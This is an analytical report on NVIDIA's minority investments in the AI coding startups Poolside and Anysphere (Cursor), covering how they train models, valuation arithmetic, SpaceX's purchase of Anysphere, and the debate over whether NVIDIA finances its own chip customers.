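# NVIDIA's stakes in the AI coding startups Poolside and Anysphere (Cursor)

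## The two companies and how NVIDIA invests in startups

NVIDIA, the California company that dominates the market for AI chips, has invested in two startups that automate programming. Poolside trains its own AI models for writing software, and Anysphere makes Cursor, an editor in which developers write code with the help of AI. NVIDIA joined a funding round at Poolside in October 2024 and another at Anysphere in November 2025, both alongside other investors. In August 2026, the rocket and AI company SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, and NVIDIA agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a license to its model-building software.

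### From completing lines to finishing tasks

Both startups work on automated software engineering, the use of AI to write, test, fix and maintain software. The earliest tools offered autocomplete, in which a model proposed the rest of a line that a developer had started. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Anysphere's research team, describes how companies then trained models to follow instructions, which produced assistants that could answer a request such as "write a function that sorts these names". The developer still had to run the result and correct it. A coding agent also does this work. Given a description of a problem, it searches the project's files, edits them and runs the tests. If the tests fail, the agent tries to fix its mistakes, according to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026).

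In March 2025, Cursor had about 2.5 users of Tab, its line-completion feature, for every user of its agents. By early 2026, it had two agent users for every Tab user. The Latent Space podcast episode *Cursor's Third Era* took this reversal as a sign that the traditional code editor was falling out of use. In *Meet the new Cursor*, Anysphere co-founders Truell and Asif wrote that within a year their own staff had gone from editing files by hand to having agents write most of their code. Anysphere sells agents, so its staff are hardly typical programmers, but the usage figures also cover its customers.

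Agents need far more computing power than autocomplete did. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token requires computation. An agent calls its model many times during a task, and each call processes the whole conversation so far, according to *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on reducing these costs. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has processed 2,000, then 4,000, then 6,000 and so on, or about 2.5 million in total. Caching repeated text lowers the bill but not this total. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding consumes orders of magnitude more tokens than chat, and that the text a model reads costs more in total than the text it writes.

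Training takes chips as well. Poolside used 6,144 of NVIDIA's H200 chips for the first and longest stage of training Laguna M.1, the larger of two models it describes in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Anysphere's announcement of *Composer*, Cursor's first agent model, mentions training software that scales to thousands of NVIDIA chips. So both startups depended on NVIDIA's hardware. Coding agents also need infrastructure around training, which *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* argues is the main obstacle to building them, more than the size of the model.

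### Poolside and the case for code as a route to general intelligence

Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of the code-hosting site GitHub, and Eiso Kant founded Poolside in San Francisco in April 2023. From the start they described coding as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *Poolside's journey to AGI*, an essay they co-wrote with Wang, Zinov and colleagues, argues that models need fresh experience to keep improving, because good text is limited and text on the web mostly records finished work without the reasoning behind it. A model can get that experience by trial and error if it has a way to tell success from failure. Software makes this easy because a computer can compile and test a program without anyone touching the physical world. The essay also argues that skill at programming should carry over to other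 work, because programming takes planning and broad knowledge.

The last step is the most open to doubt. Some early evidence comes from Poolside's own tests of Laguna XS.2, its smaller model, before it had any training by trial and error. The model scored 29.3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while the best of three open-weight models of similar size (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) scored 24.4. But on MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 58.8, against 82.9 for a model from Nemotron, NVIDIA's own open-weight family. Reading a great deal of code did not by itself make the model strong all round, and these scores don't show whether practice at coding would.

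Poolside sells a platform that runs agents inside a customer's own security boundary and keeps records for auditors, according to AI Engineer's *The Messy Reality of Scale*, a profile for a developers' conference. That suits organizations that cannot send their source code to an outside company's servers. In *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, the Chinese financial journalist 杨 describes government and defense software as Poolside's particular focus. Poolside also gives models away. It released the weights of Laguna XS.2 with the technical report, and now offers Laguna M.1 as well on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Neither was the strongest coding model of its time. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, M.1 solved 45.8% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 59.1%.

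### How a model learns from running code

Poolside calls its central method reinforcement learning from code execution feedback. The model writes code, a computer runs it against tests, and the outcome determines how the model's parameters change.

Suppose a calendar program counts 1 day from 28 February to 1 March 2024, when the right answer is 2 because 2024 was a leap year. A programmer later fixed the bug, and the project's public history includes both the fix and its tests. Poolside's software would turn this record into an exercise by giving the model the problem and the project as it stood before the fix, while hiding the tests. The exercise is valid only if the tests pass with the programmer's fix and fail without it. Poolside kept between 30,000 and 60,000 exercises from about 236,000 recorded changes.

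The model now makes, say, four attempts at the same exercise. One adds a day to every count that runs from February into March. That gives the right answer for 2024 but the wrong one for 2023, which the hidden tests also check, so the attempt fails. Two more attempts crash. The fourth works out whether the year is a leap year and passes, so it earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0.

The training software then compares each attempt with the rest of its group by computing an "advantage":

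A = r − b

Here r is the attempt's own reward and b is the average reward of the other attempts, with longer attempts counting for more. If all four are equally long, the successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure has 0 − 1/3, or about −0.33. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all the attempts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attempts don't change the parameters. Poolside therefore drops exercises that an earlier version of the model always or never solved, and uses the hard ones that remain more often.

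The quality of the tests limits what the model can learn this way. A profile by the investment research publisher Contrary Research lists efficiency and security among the things Poolside's method rewards. In the recipe for the Laguna models, however, passing the tests is the only source of positive reward on coding tasks. The model receives small penalties for malformed commands and for giving up early, but slow or insecure code gets the full reward unless it fails a test.

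Other groups also train models on execution feedback. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents one method, and Anysphere trains Composer by having it attempt coding tasks. Poolside's infrastructure is harder to copy. It can run code from roughly one million software projects, with several thousand isolated environments active at once. The method also uses a lot of chips to produce attempts, and Poolside assigned two to three times as many to this as to updating the model.

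### Anysphere: an editor first, a model later

Anysphere entered the same market with a code editor, Cursor. Four MIT classmates, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, founded the company in 2022, according to a separate Contrary Research profile. They built Cursor from a copy of VS Code, Microsoft's open-source editor, so developers who already knew VS Code had little to relearn. By December 2025 Cursor had more than a million daily users and 50,000 business customers. Individual subscriptions start at $20 a month, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Cursor was renamed Grok Build in November 2026, after the sale to SpaceX.

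At first Anysphere trained only a small model for line completion and relied on models from labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic for harder work, so it was paying suppliers that also sold coding agents. It released its own agent model, Composer, on 29 October 2025 (Willison, 2025). Anysphere promoted Composer for its speed. By the company's own measurements, it produced text four times as fast as models of similar ability.

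Unlike Poolside, which trained its Laguna models from scratch on more than 30 trillion tokens, Anysphere built Composer 2, from March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Anysphere trained Kimi further on code, then applied reinforcement learning in copies of the Cursor environment. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a test Anysphere assembled from its own engineers' work, up from Kimi's 36.0. The gain on a public test, SWE-bench Multilingual, is less clear. Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi scored 65.1 when Anysphere ran it and 73.0 when Moonshot reported its own result. The extra training clearly helped with the kind of work Cursor's users do, and starting from Kimi spared Anysphere the cost of building a large model from scratch.

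### What a minority stake buys

A minority stake is less than half of a company's voting shares. On its own, it does not let the holder choose the managers or set the strategy, but it gives them a claim on the proceeds if the company is sold or goes public. Startup investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything if the company sells for a disappointing price. Many contracts also give investors regular financial reports or the right to join later funding rounds, and some give them a board seat.

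Investors and the company first agree on what the company is worth without the new money, which is the pre-money valuation. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation, and an investor's share is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation. For example, TNW's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026) put NVIDIA's latest investment in Poolside at $1 billion on a pre-money valuation of $12 billion. If nobody else invests at the same time, the post-money valuation is $13 billion and NVIDIA gets 1/13 of the company, or 7.7%. If the $12 billion had been the post-money valuation, the share would have been 8.3%.

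News reports often give a valuation without saying whether it is pre-money or post-money, and the difference matters more when a round is large relative to the company. In a $500 million round at $3 billion, the figures commonly given for Poolside in 2024, all the investors together get 16.7% of the company if the valuation is post-money and 14.3% if it is pre-money. Later rounds reduce existing holders' percentages because the company issues new shares. An investor who holds 7.7% and buys no shares in a round where the company sells 10% of itself ends up with 6.9%.

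### Corporate investments and NVentures

NVIDIA invests in startups through its corporate development team, led by Vishal Bhagwati, and its venture capital arm, NVentures, led by Sid Siddeek. In a blog post about its 2023 investments, NVIDIA described its corporate investments as strategic collaborations meant to improve its own platform and expand the ecosystem of companies around it. NVentures also looks for companies that use NVIDIA's technology, but it lists "strong financial returns" among its aims. Roughly speaking, a corporate investment can succeed for NVIDIA even if the shares do poorly, provided that it leads to chip sales or useful technology. NVIDIA also runs Inception, a separate, free support program for startups.

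NVIDIA's corporate side has made more deals than NVentures. Temkin's *Nvidia's AI empire*, in TechCrunch, cites PitchBook figures of nearly 67 venture deals in 2025, not counting 30 by NVentures. In 2022 the corporate side made 12, according to Invezz's *How Nvidia is funding the AI boom with billions in global startups* (2026), and NVentures made one. Temkin lists both Cursor and Poolside among NVIDIA's deals and calls Cursor a "strategic investment", but does not say which arm made either investment. The corporate side seems the more likely investor, but that is an inference.

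NVIDIA had a commercial reason to invest widely. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are among its largest customers, were designing their own chips. IEEE ComSoc's *FT* (2025), a summary of Financial Times reporting, pointed out that smaller AI companies could therefore matter more to NVIDIA's future sales. Palazzolo's *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* counted Poolside among the young labs NVIDIA was supporting. That motive fits Poolside better than Anysphere, which had a large business before it trained a large model.

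The two stakes have three main explanations. NVIDIA may have expected both companies to become more valuable as AI took over programming work. It may have been financing buyers of its chips, so that some of the money it invested would return as revenue. Or it may have been acquiring software, and the people who know how to use it, to build its own models.

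## Anysphere and the view that NVIDIA is betting on automated programming

Anysphere is the best evidence for the idea that NVIDIA was betting on automated programming. NVIDIA's engineers were already using Cursor when the company bought its shares, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, had publicly praised the product. But the stake was small, and NVIDIA held it for only nine months before SpaceX bought Anysphere.

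### The November 2025 round

On 13 November 2025, Anysphere, which also calls itself Cursor, announced that it had raised $2.3 billion at a post-money valuation of $29.3 billion. The investment firms Accel and Coatue led the round, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Cursor Raises Funds at $29.3 Billion Valuation* (2025). In the announcement, the company named NVIDIA, Google and Coatue as new investors (Cursor, 2025). Existing shareholders Accel, Thrive, Andreessen Horowitz and DST also took part.

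Investors in the round together bought about 7.8% of Anysphere ($2.3 billion at a $29.3 billion valuation), so NVIDIA got less than that. The announcement doesn't give the size of NVIDIA's investment. If the seven named investors had split the round equally, each would have paid about $330 million for 1.1% of the company. This is only a rough guide, because lead investors usually pay more than the others.

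NVIDIA invested in Anysphere late. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Anysphere's valuation rose from $2.5 billion in December 2024 to $9.9 billion in June 2025. It then almost tripled in five months. By November, annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $1 billion, so the new investors were paying up to 29 times annualized revenue. Anysphere said its revenue from business customers grew a hundredfold during 2025, but did not give the starting figure.

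To profit at that price, the investors needed Anysphere to keep growing quickly, or another buyer to pay even more. Either way, they were relying on AI to do a growing share of the world's programming. That expectation was presumably the venture capital firms' main reason to invest. NVIDIA may have had other reasons, because it was also Anysphere's customer and supplied the chips behind its models.

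### NVIDIA's own use of Cursor

A month before the round, Huang told the trading firm Citadel Securities in an interview that all of NVIDIA's engineers used Cursor. In *Jensen Huang says every Nvidia engineer now codes with Cursor*, Gülen (2025) reports that he also named six startups he considered important to a future workforce of "humans and digital humans". Three of the six (Cursor, Replit and Lovable) make AI tools for building software.

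Huang pressed his staff to use such tools, telling them that if AI doesn't yet work for a task, they should "use it until it does", according to AI Magazine's *Why Nvidia CEO Wants ‘Every Task’ to be Automated With AI*. He did not expect this to shrink NVIDIA's workforce. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had hired several thousand people in its latest quarter and that Huang thought it was still about 10,000 short.

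Anysphere has used Huang's enthusiasm to advertise Cursor. On a page for prospective business customers, it quotes him calling Cursor "my favorite enterprise AI service" and saying that AI now assists all of NVIDIA's engineers, "some 40,000". That number is loose. NVIDIA had 36,000 employees of all kinds at the end of its 2025 fiscal year, so even after more hiring, 40,000 engineers would be close to the entire company. Huang also credits the gain in productivity to AI in general, and the engineers may use other AI tools besides Cursor.

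Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia now produces three times as much code as before AI* gives a lower figure of more than 30,000 engineers using a version of Cursor specialized for NVIDIA. It also reports that the number of code commits (sets of changes that a programmer saves to a project's shared history) inside NVIDIA tripled after the company gave AI programming tools to all its engineers.

That is weak evidence of higher productivity. Engineers can make more commits by saving smaller changes more often, and a growing company makes more commits anyway. NVIDIA's workforce grew by 22% in fiscal 2025 alone. Several readers complained below the article that the figure measures how much code NVIDIA writes, not how good it is. A better test would compare how many features similar teams finished with and without Cursor, and how many bugs users later found. Anysphere also stood to gain from an impressive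 number, as did NVIDIA, as a shareholder in Anysphere and a seller of AI chips.

Still, few investors can have known Cursor as well as NVIDIA did. The company had given it to tens of thousands of engineers, some of whom write very demanding software, and bought shares after seeing the results.

### Was the stake a bet on automated programming?

NVIDIA's other investments strengthen the case. It backed Poolside in October 2024, when automated programming was much less proven as a business, and it invested in Reflection AI, a lab that began with coding agents. It also holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell coding agents that compete with Cursor. An investor who believed AI would take over much of programming but didn't know which company would win might well choose holdings like these.

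However, NVIDIA's holdings would look much the same if it had no particular view about programming. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that NVIDIA spent that sum on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026. NVIDIA's finance chief described these investments as focused on frontier labs, companies that finance infrastructure, and other private firms. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Huang was "spreading money around" to keep the ecosystem going. An investor that buys into most of the well-known AI startups will own stakes in some coding companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also do far more than sell coding agents, so NVIDIA's stakes in them are poor evidence of a view about code.

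NVIDIA's role in the round is also weak evidence against the view that it is betting on automated programming. Accel and Coatue led the round, and lead investors normally negotiate the price and examine the company most closely, so NVIDIA accepted terms that others had set. But corporate investors often leave that work to venture capital firms. The timing seems to be stronger evidence. An investor who believed unusually strongly in coding agents could have tried to buy into Anysphere in 2024, at less than a tenth of the price. NVIDIA joined after the company had reached a billion dollars in annualized revenue and most large technology investors could see that it was succeeding. NVIDIA's early investment in Poolside is better evidence of conviction, though Poolside also planned to train large models and so needed many chips.

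NVIDIA may also have wanted to stay close to Anysphere as a useful supplier. In *Coding assistant Cursor raises $2.3bn five months after its previous round*, Szkutak (2025) described NVIDIA and Google as strategic investors and noted that NVIDIA already bought Cursor for its staff and Google already supplied some of the AI models inside it. If tens of thousands of engineers depend on a startup's product, their employer has reason to want the startup well funded and attentive to the employer's needs.

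But a minority stake is a poor way to secure a supplier. NVIDIA could have asked for guarantees in its contract with Anysphere, and as a very large customer it would have had some bargaining power. The shares gave it no control over who owned the company, as the sale to SpaceX soon showed. And if NVIDIA wanted to protect its supply of the tool, it presumably expected to keep needing it, which implies some belief in AI programming.

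NVIDIA was also a supplier to Anysphere. Anysphere trained Composer, its own coding model, on NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025). Its engineers wrote parts of the software in PTX, a low-level language specific to NVIDIA's chips, which made some components more than three times as fast. They would have to rewrite those parts to run them on another maker's hardware. Google, which designs its own AI chips, was joining the same round, so NVIDIA may have wanted to take part too. This is speculation, but that motive would give NVIDIA a reason to invest even if it expected only an average return.

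Huang believed that coding agents were useful and that nearly every engineer should have one. There is little evidence that NVIDIA expected AI to replace most human programmers. Huang was trying to hire more people while telling employees to automate their tasks, which suggests that he expected engineers with AI to produce much more software. NVIDIA would benefit greatly from that because agents use so much computing power, so its bet on programming is hard to separate from its interest in selling chips.

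### Why automated programming matters for AI risk

People concerned with AI risk watch coding agents because much of AI research consists of writing code to prepare data, train models and run experiments. If agents take over this work, each generation of models can help build the next, and progress could outpace people's ability to test new models and check the code that agents write. Some of this is already happening. Fortune described NVIDIA's strategy as using "AI to build AI", and agents write most of the code at Anysphere, which also trains models. Research also depends on chips and on choosing good experiments, so writing code ten times faster would not make research ten times faster. Poolside's goal of reaching AGI is more ambitious than Anysphere's. Its audit records and secure installations help customers trace what an agent did and protect their source code, but they don't determine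 when a model would be too dangerous to train or release. Anysphere's funding announcement promotes Cursor as a way to write secure code, but that is also a separate issue from the risks of automating AI research.

### The sale to SpaceX

In mid-April 2026, Anysphere was in talks to raise at least $2 billion more at a valuation of $50 billion. Sacra lists NVIDIA and Battery Ventures as possible participants, with Thrive and Andreessen Horowitz expected to lead. If NVIDIA had invested, it would have paid about 1.7 times its November price after five months as a shareholder, a clearer sign of conviction than its first purchase. But Anysphere had not announced the round when it agreed to a sale, and NVIDIA's interest may have gone no further than talks.

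In the same month, Anysphere and SpaceX announced a partnership to build tools for coding and office work. Under the deal, SpaceX could buy Anysphere for $60 billion later in the year or else pay $10 billion for the joint work, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy* (2026). Nusca (2026) reported that on 16 June SpaceX announced a binding agreement to buy Anysphere entirely with its own shares, which had begun trading at $135 each only days earlier.

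SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere took effect on 14 August. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wanted to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and his AI business had won few corporate customers, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Anysphere gained access to SpaceX's computing infrastructure, which it called the largest fleet of AI chips in the world.

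The table compares Anysphere's successive valuations with the one at which NVIDIA invested.

| Date | Event | Valuation | Multiple of NVIDIA's entry valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Funding round | $2.5 billion | 0.09 |
| June 2025 | Funding round | $9.9 billion | 0.34 |
| November 2025 | NVIDIA invests | $29.3 billion | 1.00 |
| April 2026 | Talks on a new round | $50 billion | 1.71 |
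| August 2026 | SpaceX completes its purchase | $60 billion | 2.05 |

NVIDIA therefore roughly doubled its money in nine months, at least on paper. Two things could change that result. Anysphere may have issued new shares after November, for example to employees, which would have reduced NVIDIA's percentage. And NVIDIA received SpaceX shares instead of cash, so its gain depends on their price. Anysphere's shareholders received about 389.29 million of them, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026). If those shares made up the whole $60 billion, the deal valued each at about $154. The multiple is then:

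M = (60 / 29.3) × (1 − d) × (P / 154)

Here d is the fraction by which new shares reduced NVIDIA's percentage, and P is the current price of a SpaceX share. At the end of September, P was about $151, which makes M 2.0 with no dilution and 1.9 with 5% dilution.

### What NVIDIA received

On 30 June, six weeks before the Anysphere deal closed, NVIDIA held about 122.8 million SpaceX shares worth nearly $21 billion, according to a regulatory filing reported by Doan (2026). NVIDIA had invested $10 billion in xAI, Musk's AI company, in January 2026 (TechSpot, 2026), and SpaceX later took over xAI.

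That filing was a Form 13F, a quarterly list of US-traded shares that large investors must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. NVIDIA's next one, for 30 September, lists 130.5 million SpaceX shares, an increase of 7.7 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026). Beren (2026) notes in *SpaceX Just Passed Intel as Nvidia’s Largest Holding* that the filing does not give the source of the extra shares. The Anysphere deal is an obvious candidate, because it closed that quarter and paid shareholders in SpaceX stock.

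If all 7.7 million shares came from the deal, NVIDIA owned about 2.0% of Anysphere (7.7/389.29) at the time of the sale. At the November valuation, a 2.0% stake cost about $580 million, a quarter of the round. The shares NVIDIA received for its stake were worth almost $1.2 billion at the deal price.

This estimate could be too high or too low. NVIDIA may have bought some of the extra shares separately, in which case it owned less of Anysphere. It owned more if it sold some SpaceX shares during the quarter or was still waiting for part of its payment. Dilution would raise the original cost slightly. NVIDIA's report for the quarter to 26 July (NVIDIA, 2026) gives only the total value of its stakes in private companies, so it can't confirm the estimate.

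Even $580 million is small by NVIDIA's standards. It is about 6% of what the company put into xAI two months later, and 1% of what it spent on shares in the nine months to October 2026. The comparison with xAI is a little unfair, since Anysphere was raising only $2.3 billion and NVIDIA could not have invested $10 billion in that round. Still, Anysphere seems to have been a minor holding, whatever Huang thought of the product.

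NVIDIA's SpaceX shares are also a much less direct bet on programming, because Cursor is one product of a company that launches rockets and runs a large AI business. NVIDIA kept these shares through September while selling a quarter of its stake in the chipmaker Intel, but it may not have been free to sell the SpaceX shares. Beren reports that $21.0 billion of NVIDIA's equity holdings were under sale restrictions, which newly listed companies like SpaceX often impose.

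SpaceX is also an important customer for NVIDIA. On 24 August, ten days after the sale closed, NVIDIA (2026) announced that SpaceX's AI division would use its Vera processors to run agents and would expand its data centers with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems. Anysphere's new owner could afford far more of NVIDIA's chips than the startup could have bought by itself.

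## Poolside in 2024 and 2025 and the view that NVIDIA finances its own customers

The idea that NVIDIA invests in startups so that they can buy its chips fits Poolside better than Anysphere. In late 2025, Poolside was trying to raise $2 billion, up to half of it from NVIDIA, to pay for about 40,000 NVIDIA chips. But Poolside missed its deadline and lost the chips, and NVIDIA probably never invested its share.

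### The first stake and the planned second one

NVIDIA first invested in Poolside in October 2024, when Bain Capital Ventures led a $500 million round, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. The round valued the company, then 18 months old, at about $3 billion. NVIDIA's part of the $500 million is not public, but NVIDIA must have received less than the 14% to 17% of Poolside that the round's several investors bought together. Some of the money presumably returned to NVIDIA, because Poolside trained its models on NVIDIA's chips.

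On 30 October 2025, Bloomberg reported that NVIDIA would invest again, on a much larger scale. Poolside was in talks to raise $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, according to Bajwa's Reuters summary. NVIDIA would put in $500 million at first, and up to $1 billion if Poolside met its fundraising targets. Poolside already had more than $1 billion in commitments, including roughly $700 million from existing investors. Chang reported in *Nvidia reportedly considers up to US$1 billion investment in AI startup Poolside* that part of the new money was meant for NVIDIA's GB300 chips.

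If Poolside had raised the full $2 billion, its post-money valuation would have been $14 billion. NVIDIA would have bought 3.6% of the company for $500 million (0.5/14) or 7.1% for $1 billion (1/14), in addition to what it still held from 2024. The condition on the second $500 million protected NVIDIA from becoming Poolside's main backer. It also meant NVIDIA would invest less if other investors stayed away, when Poolside would need the money most.

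### Project Horizon and the CoreWeave agreement

Two weeks before the Bloomberg report, Poolside had announced a partnership with CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA chips. Poolside was to become a CoreWeave customer and also lease property to it.

As a customer, Poolside would get access to more than 40,000 chips in GB300 NVL72 systems, according to CoreWeave (2025). Each system is a rack of 72 chips, so the cluster would have filled more than 550 racks. Poolside had trained Laguna M.1 on 6,144 chips of an older type. Co-founder Eiso Kant said the new cluster would let Poolside train models with trillions of parameters.

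As a landlord, Poolside would house CoreWeave's equipment at Project Horizon, a data center campus it planned to build on ranch land in West Texas. The campus would have a capacity of 2 gigawatts, built in eight phases of 250 megawatts each. The American Bazaar compares the full capacity to the power use of about 1.5 million homes. CoreWeave would lease the first phase for 15 years, with another 500 megawatts reserved for expansion, according to the American Public Power Association. On-site gas turbines would supply the electricity. Factories would assemble the data halls in 2-megawatt modules, each of which could start work as soon as it was connected.

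Horizon was an enormous project for a company that had raised $500 million a year earlier. Kant argued that a frontier lab had to be "vertically integrated from dirt to intelligence". In the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*, a person familiar with Poolside's strategy gave a more practical reason, saying the company had come to see infrastructure as the main bottleneck and went looking for land with energy.

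### How Poolside lost the cluster

In an August 2026 letter to its investors, part of which Latent Space reproduced, Poolside said that late in 2025 it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 GB300s due to start running in January. It said it missed the deadline and lost the chips. The $2 billion works out at $50,000 per chip, though it may also have covered networking, power and a period of rental.

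The Financial Times had given a somewhat different account in April, citing five people familiar with the matter. They said Poolside could not bring the first chips online by CoreWeave's deadline, and the two companies ended their contract. CoreWeave said only that the companies had chosen different paths for "strategic and timing reasons". Both accounts could be true if Poolside missed the deadline because it couldn't pay, but there may also have been technical delays.

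Investors doubted that Poolside could train models as good as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the same article. Poolside needed the cluster to train such a model, but it needed a convincing model to raise money for the cluster. It told investors in August that 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s would have been enough to rival the best models of the day, which can't be checked because Poolside never got the chips. It also said that the following year's models would need a cluster more than ten times larger.

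Horizon continues on a smaller scale. Poolside moved the project into a separate business, Poolside Infrastructure Company, in January 2026. It held talks with Google and other cloud providers, seeking commitments to support 400 megawatts, but the Google talks were no longer active by April. Satellite images from March showed that crews had graded the land, according to Hoodline's *Remote West Texas AI Fortress Swears It Won’t Drain Fort Stockton Dry* (2026), and a 250-megawatt power unit was at the pre-construction stage.

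In August 2026, Poolside Infrastructure Company (2026) described Horizon as a 400-megawatt data center in development, a fifth of the original plan. TNW reported 1.2 gigawatts that month, a figure that may include later phases. The company was hiring senior managers, including a new finance chief, but did not name a tenant in its announcement.

### Did NVIDIA pay any of the 2025 money?

Reports conflict on whether NVIDIA committed to investing in Poolside. TNW wrote in August 2026 that NVIDIA had "committed" up to $1 billion the previous October. The Financial Times described the same money as under discussion. It reported in April that the whole round had stalled and that Poolside hoped its next model release would revive funding talks with NVIDIA, which suggests that NVIDIA had not already paid.

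The valuation in the August 2026 deal also suggests that the round never closed. A completed $2 billion round would have valued Poolside at $14 billion, yet NVIDIA's new investment was again made at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion. Poolside's value could have fallen in between, but it seems more likely that the two sides returned to a price they had already discussed.

There is no good evidence that NVIDIA made a smaller payment, but one cannot be ruled out because NVIDIA does not publish what it pays for each private stake. Until August 2026, its known investment in Poolside was its part of the 2024 round.

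### The case for circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, which spends some of it on the supplier's products. Under the 2025 plan, NVIDIA would invest in Poolside, Poolside would pay CoreWeave for the cluster, and CoreWeave would pay NVIDIA for the chips.

Suppose Poolside had raised the full $2 billion, half of it from NVIDIA, and had paid it all to CoreWeave. If CoreWeave had spent 60% of that on NVIDIA's hardware (a made-up figure), NVIDIA would have recorded $1.2 billion in sales. Half of that would have been NVIDIA's own money, and the rest would have come from Poolside's other investors. NVIDIA would also have owned another 7.1% of Poolside.

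Accounting rules make investing in a customer more attractive than offering it a discount. If NVIDIA cut the price of the chips by $1 billion, its revenue would be $1 billion lower. When it invests $1 billion instead, it records the full price as revenue and the shares as an asset. If the startup fails, NVIDIA has to write off the shares, but that may happen years after it reported the sale. In the meantime, other investors may mistake the sale for independent demand. Fortune criticized NVIDIA's deals on these grounds in September 2025, but noted that they seemed to account for a fairly small part of the company's revenue.

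Two possible investors in Poolside, NVIDIA and the hedge fund Magnetar, were also shareholders in CoreWeave, so they stood to gain if Poolside spent its money there. NVIDIA's stake was worth $3 billion, and CoreWeave had spent $7.5 billion on NVIDIA's chips and borrowed more than $10 billion against such chips, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz. Magnetar, which was negotiating to join Poolside's round, was CoreWeave's lead investor, according to the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

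Jim Chanos, a short seller (an investor who bets on falling share prices), is one of the best-known critics of such deals. He argues that NVIDIA puts money into loss-making companies "in order for those companies to order their chips", according to an article carried by the crypto exchange MEXC. Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before 2008, has also accused NVIDIA of circular financing. Both men can profit if NVIDIA's shares fall. The article's examples are OpenAI, xAI, CoreWeave and Nebius, all much larger than Poolside.

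### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA responded to its critics in November 2025 with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts. According to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*, the company denied using vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to its customers or invests in them. NVIDIA reported about $3.7 billion in strategic investments for the quarter and said its customers paid within 53 days on average, according to a second article on MEXC. It also argued that the startups in its portfolio raised most of their money from outside investors. Burry replied that he stood by his analysis, The American Bazaar reported.

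Prompt payment shows that NVIDIA wasn't giving customers years to pay, as some telecom equipment makers did in the late 1990s. It doesn't show that NVIDIA isn't financing them, because a customer can pay its bills on time with money NVIDIA has just invested in it. The argument about outside money is stronger, and it fits Poolside, where NVIDIA would have supplied at most half of the round.

The memo's figures supported NVIDIA at the time. NVIDIA's $3.7 billion of investments equaled 6.5% of its revenue for the quarter, which TechSpot reported as $57 billion. In the nine months to October 2026, the proportion was between 19% and 27%, assuming that revenue in the first quarter was no higher than in the second. NVIDIA spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in those nine months, and its revenue in the last two quarters was $212 billion.

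Tunguz compares NVIDIA with Lucent, a telecom equipment maker whose commitments to finance its customers reached 24% of its revenue around 1999 and 2000. NVIDIA's percentage is now in a similar range, but the comparison is rough because some of the companies it invests in are not significant customers, and shares can gain value in a way that Lucent's loans could not.

By August 2026, critics were looking at far larger arrangements than the one with Poolside. NVIDIA was providing $105 billion in financial backing for a data center campus in Ohio, with OpenAI as the tenant. It was also working with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. According to 华尔街见闻's *回应“5000亿美元融资质疑*, Huang said this was third-party capital and the investors would examine each project independently. Chanos likened the plan to the financial engineering before the 2008 crisis.

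Huang defended NVIDIA's approach on CNBC later that month. He said that no earlier generation of startups had needed tens of billions of dollars, and that the new AI labs lacked the credit ratings and financial history to borrow cheaply (卞, *黄仁勋再斥“循环融资”质疑*, 2026). He said NVIDIA could help, and he thought the risk was low because another customer could use the same computing equipment if a lab got into trouble. He also said that NVIDIA wanted the labs to build on its technology (IT之家, *英伟达黄仁勋驳斥“循环融资”质疑*, 2026). Huang therefore accepts that NVIDIA invests in customers partly to win their business, but disputes that the demand is artificial.

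### Was NVIDIA trying to buy a sale?

The Poolside investment was too small to matter much to NVIDIA's sales. Even if all of a $1 billion investment had come back as revenue, it would have been 1.8% of the $57 billion NVIDIA reported for one quarter in November 2025, and 0.9% of the $115.8 billion it reported a year later. This doesn't settle the wider argument, because NVIDIA made dozens of small investments in 2025, and together they could add up.

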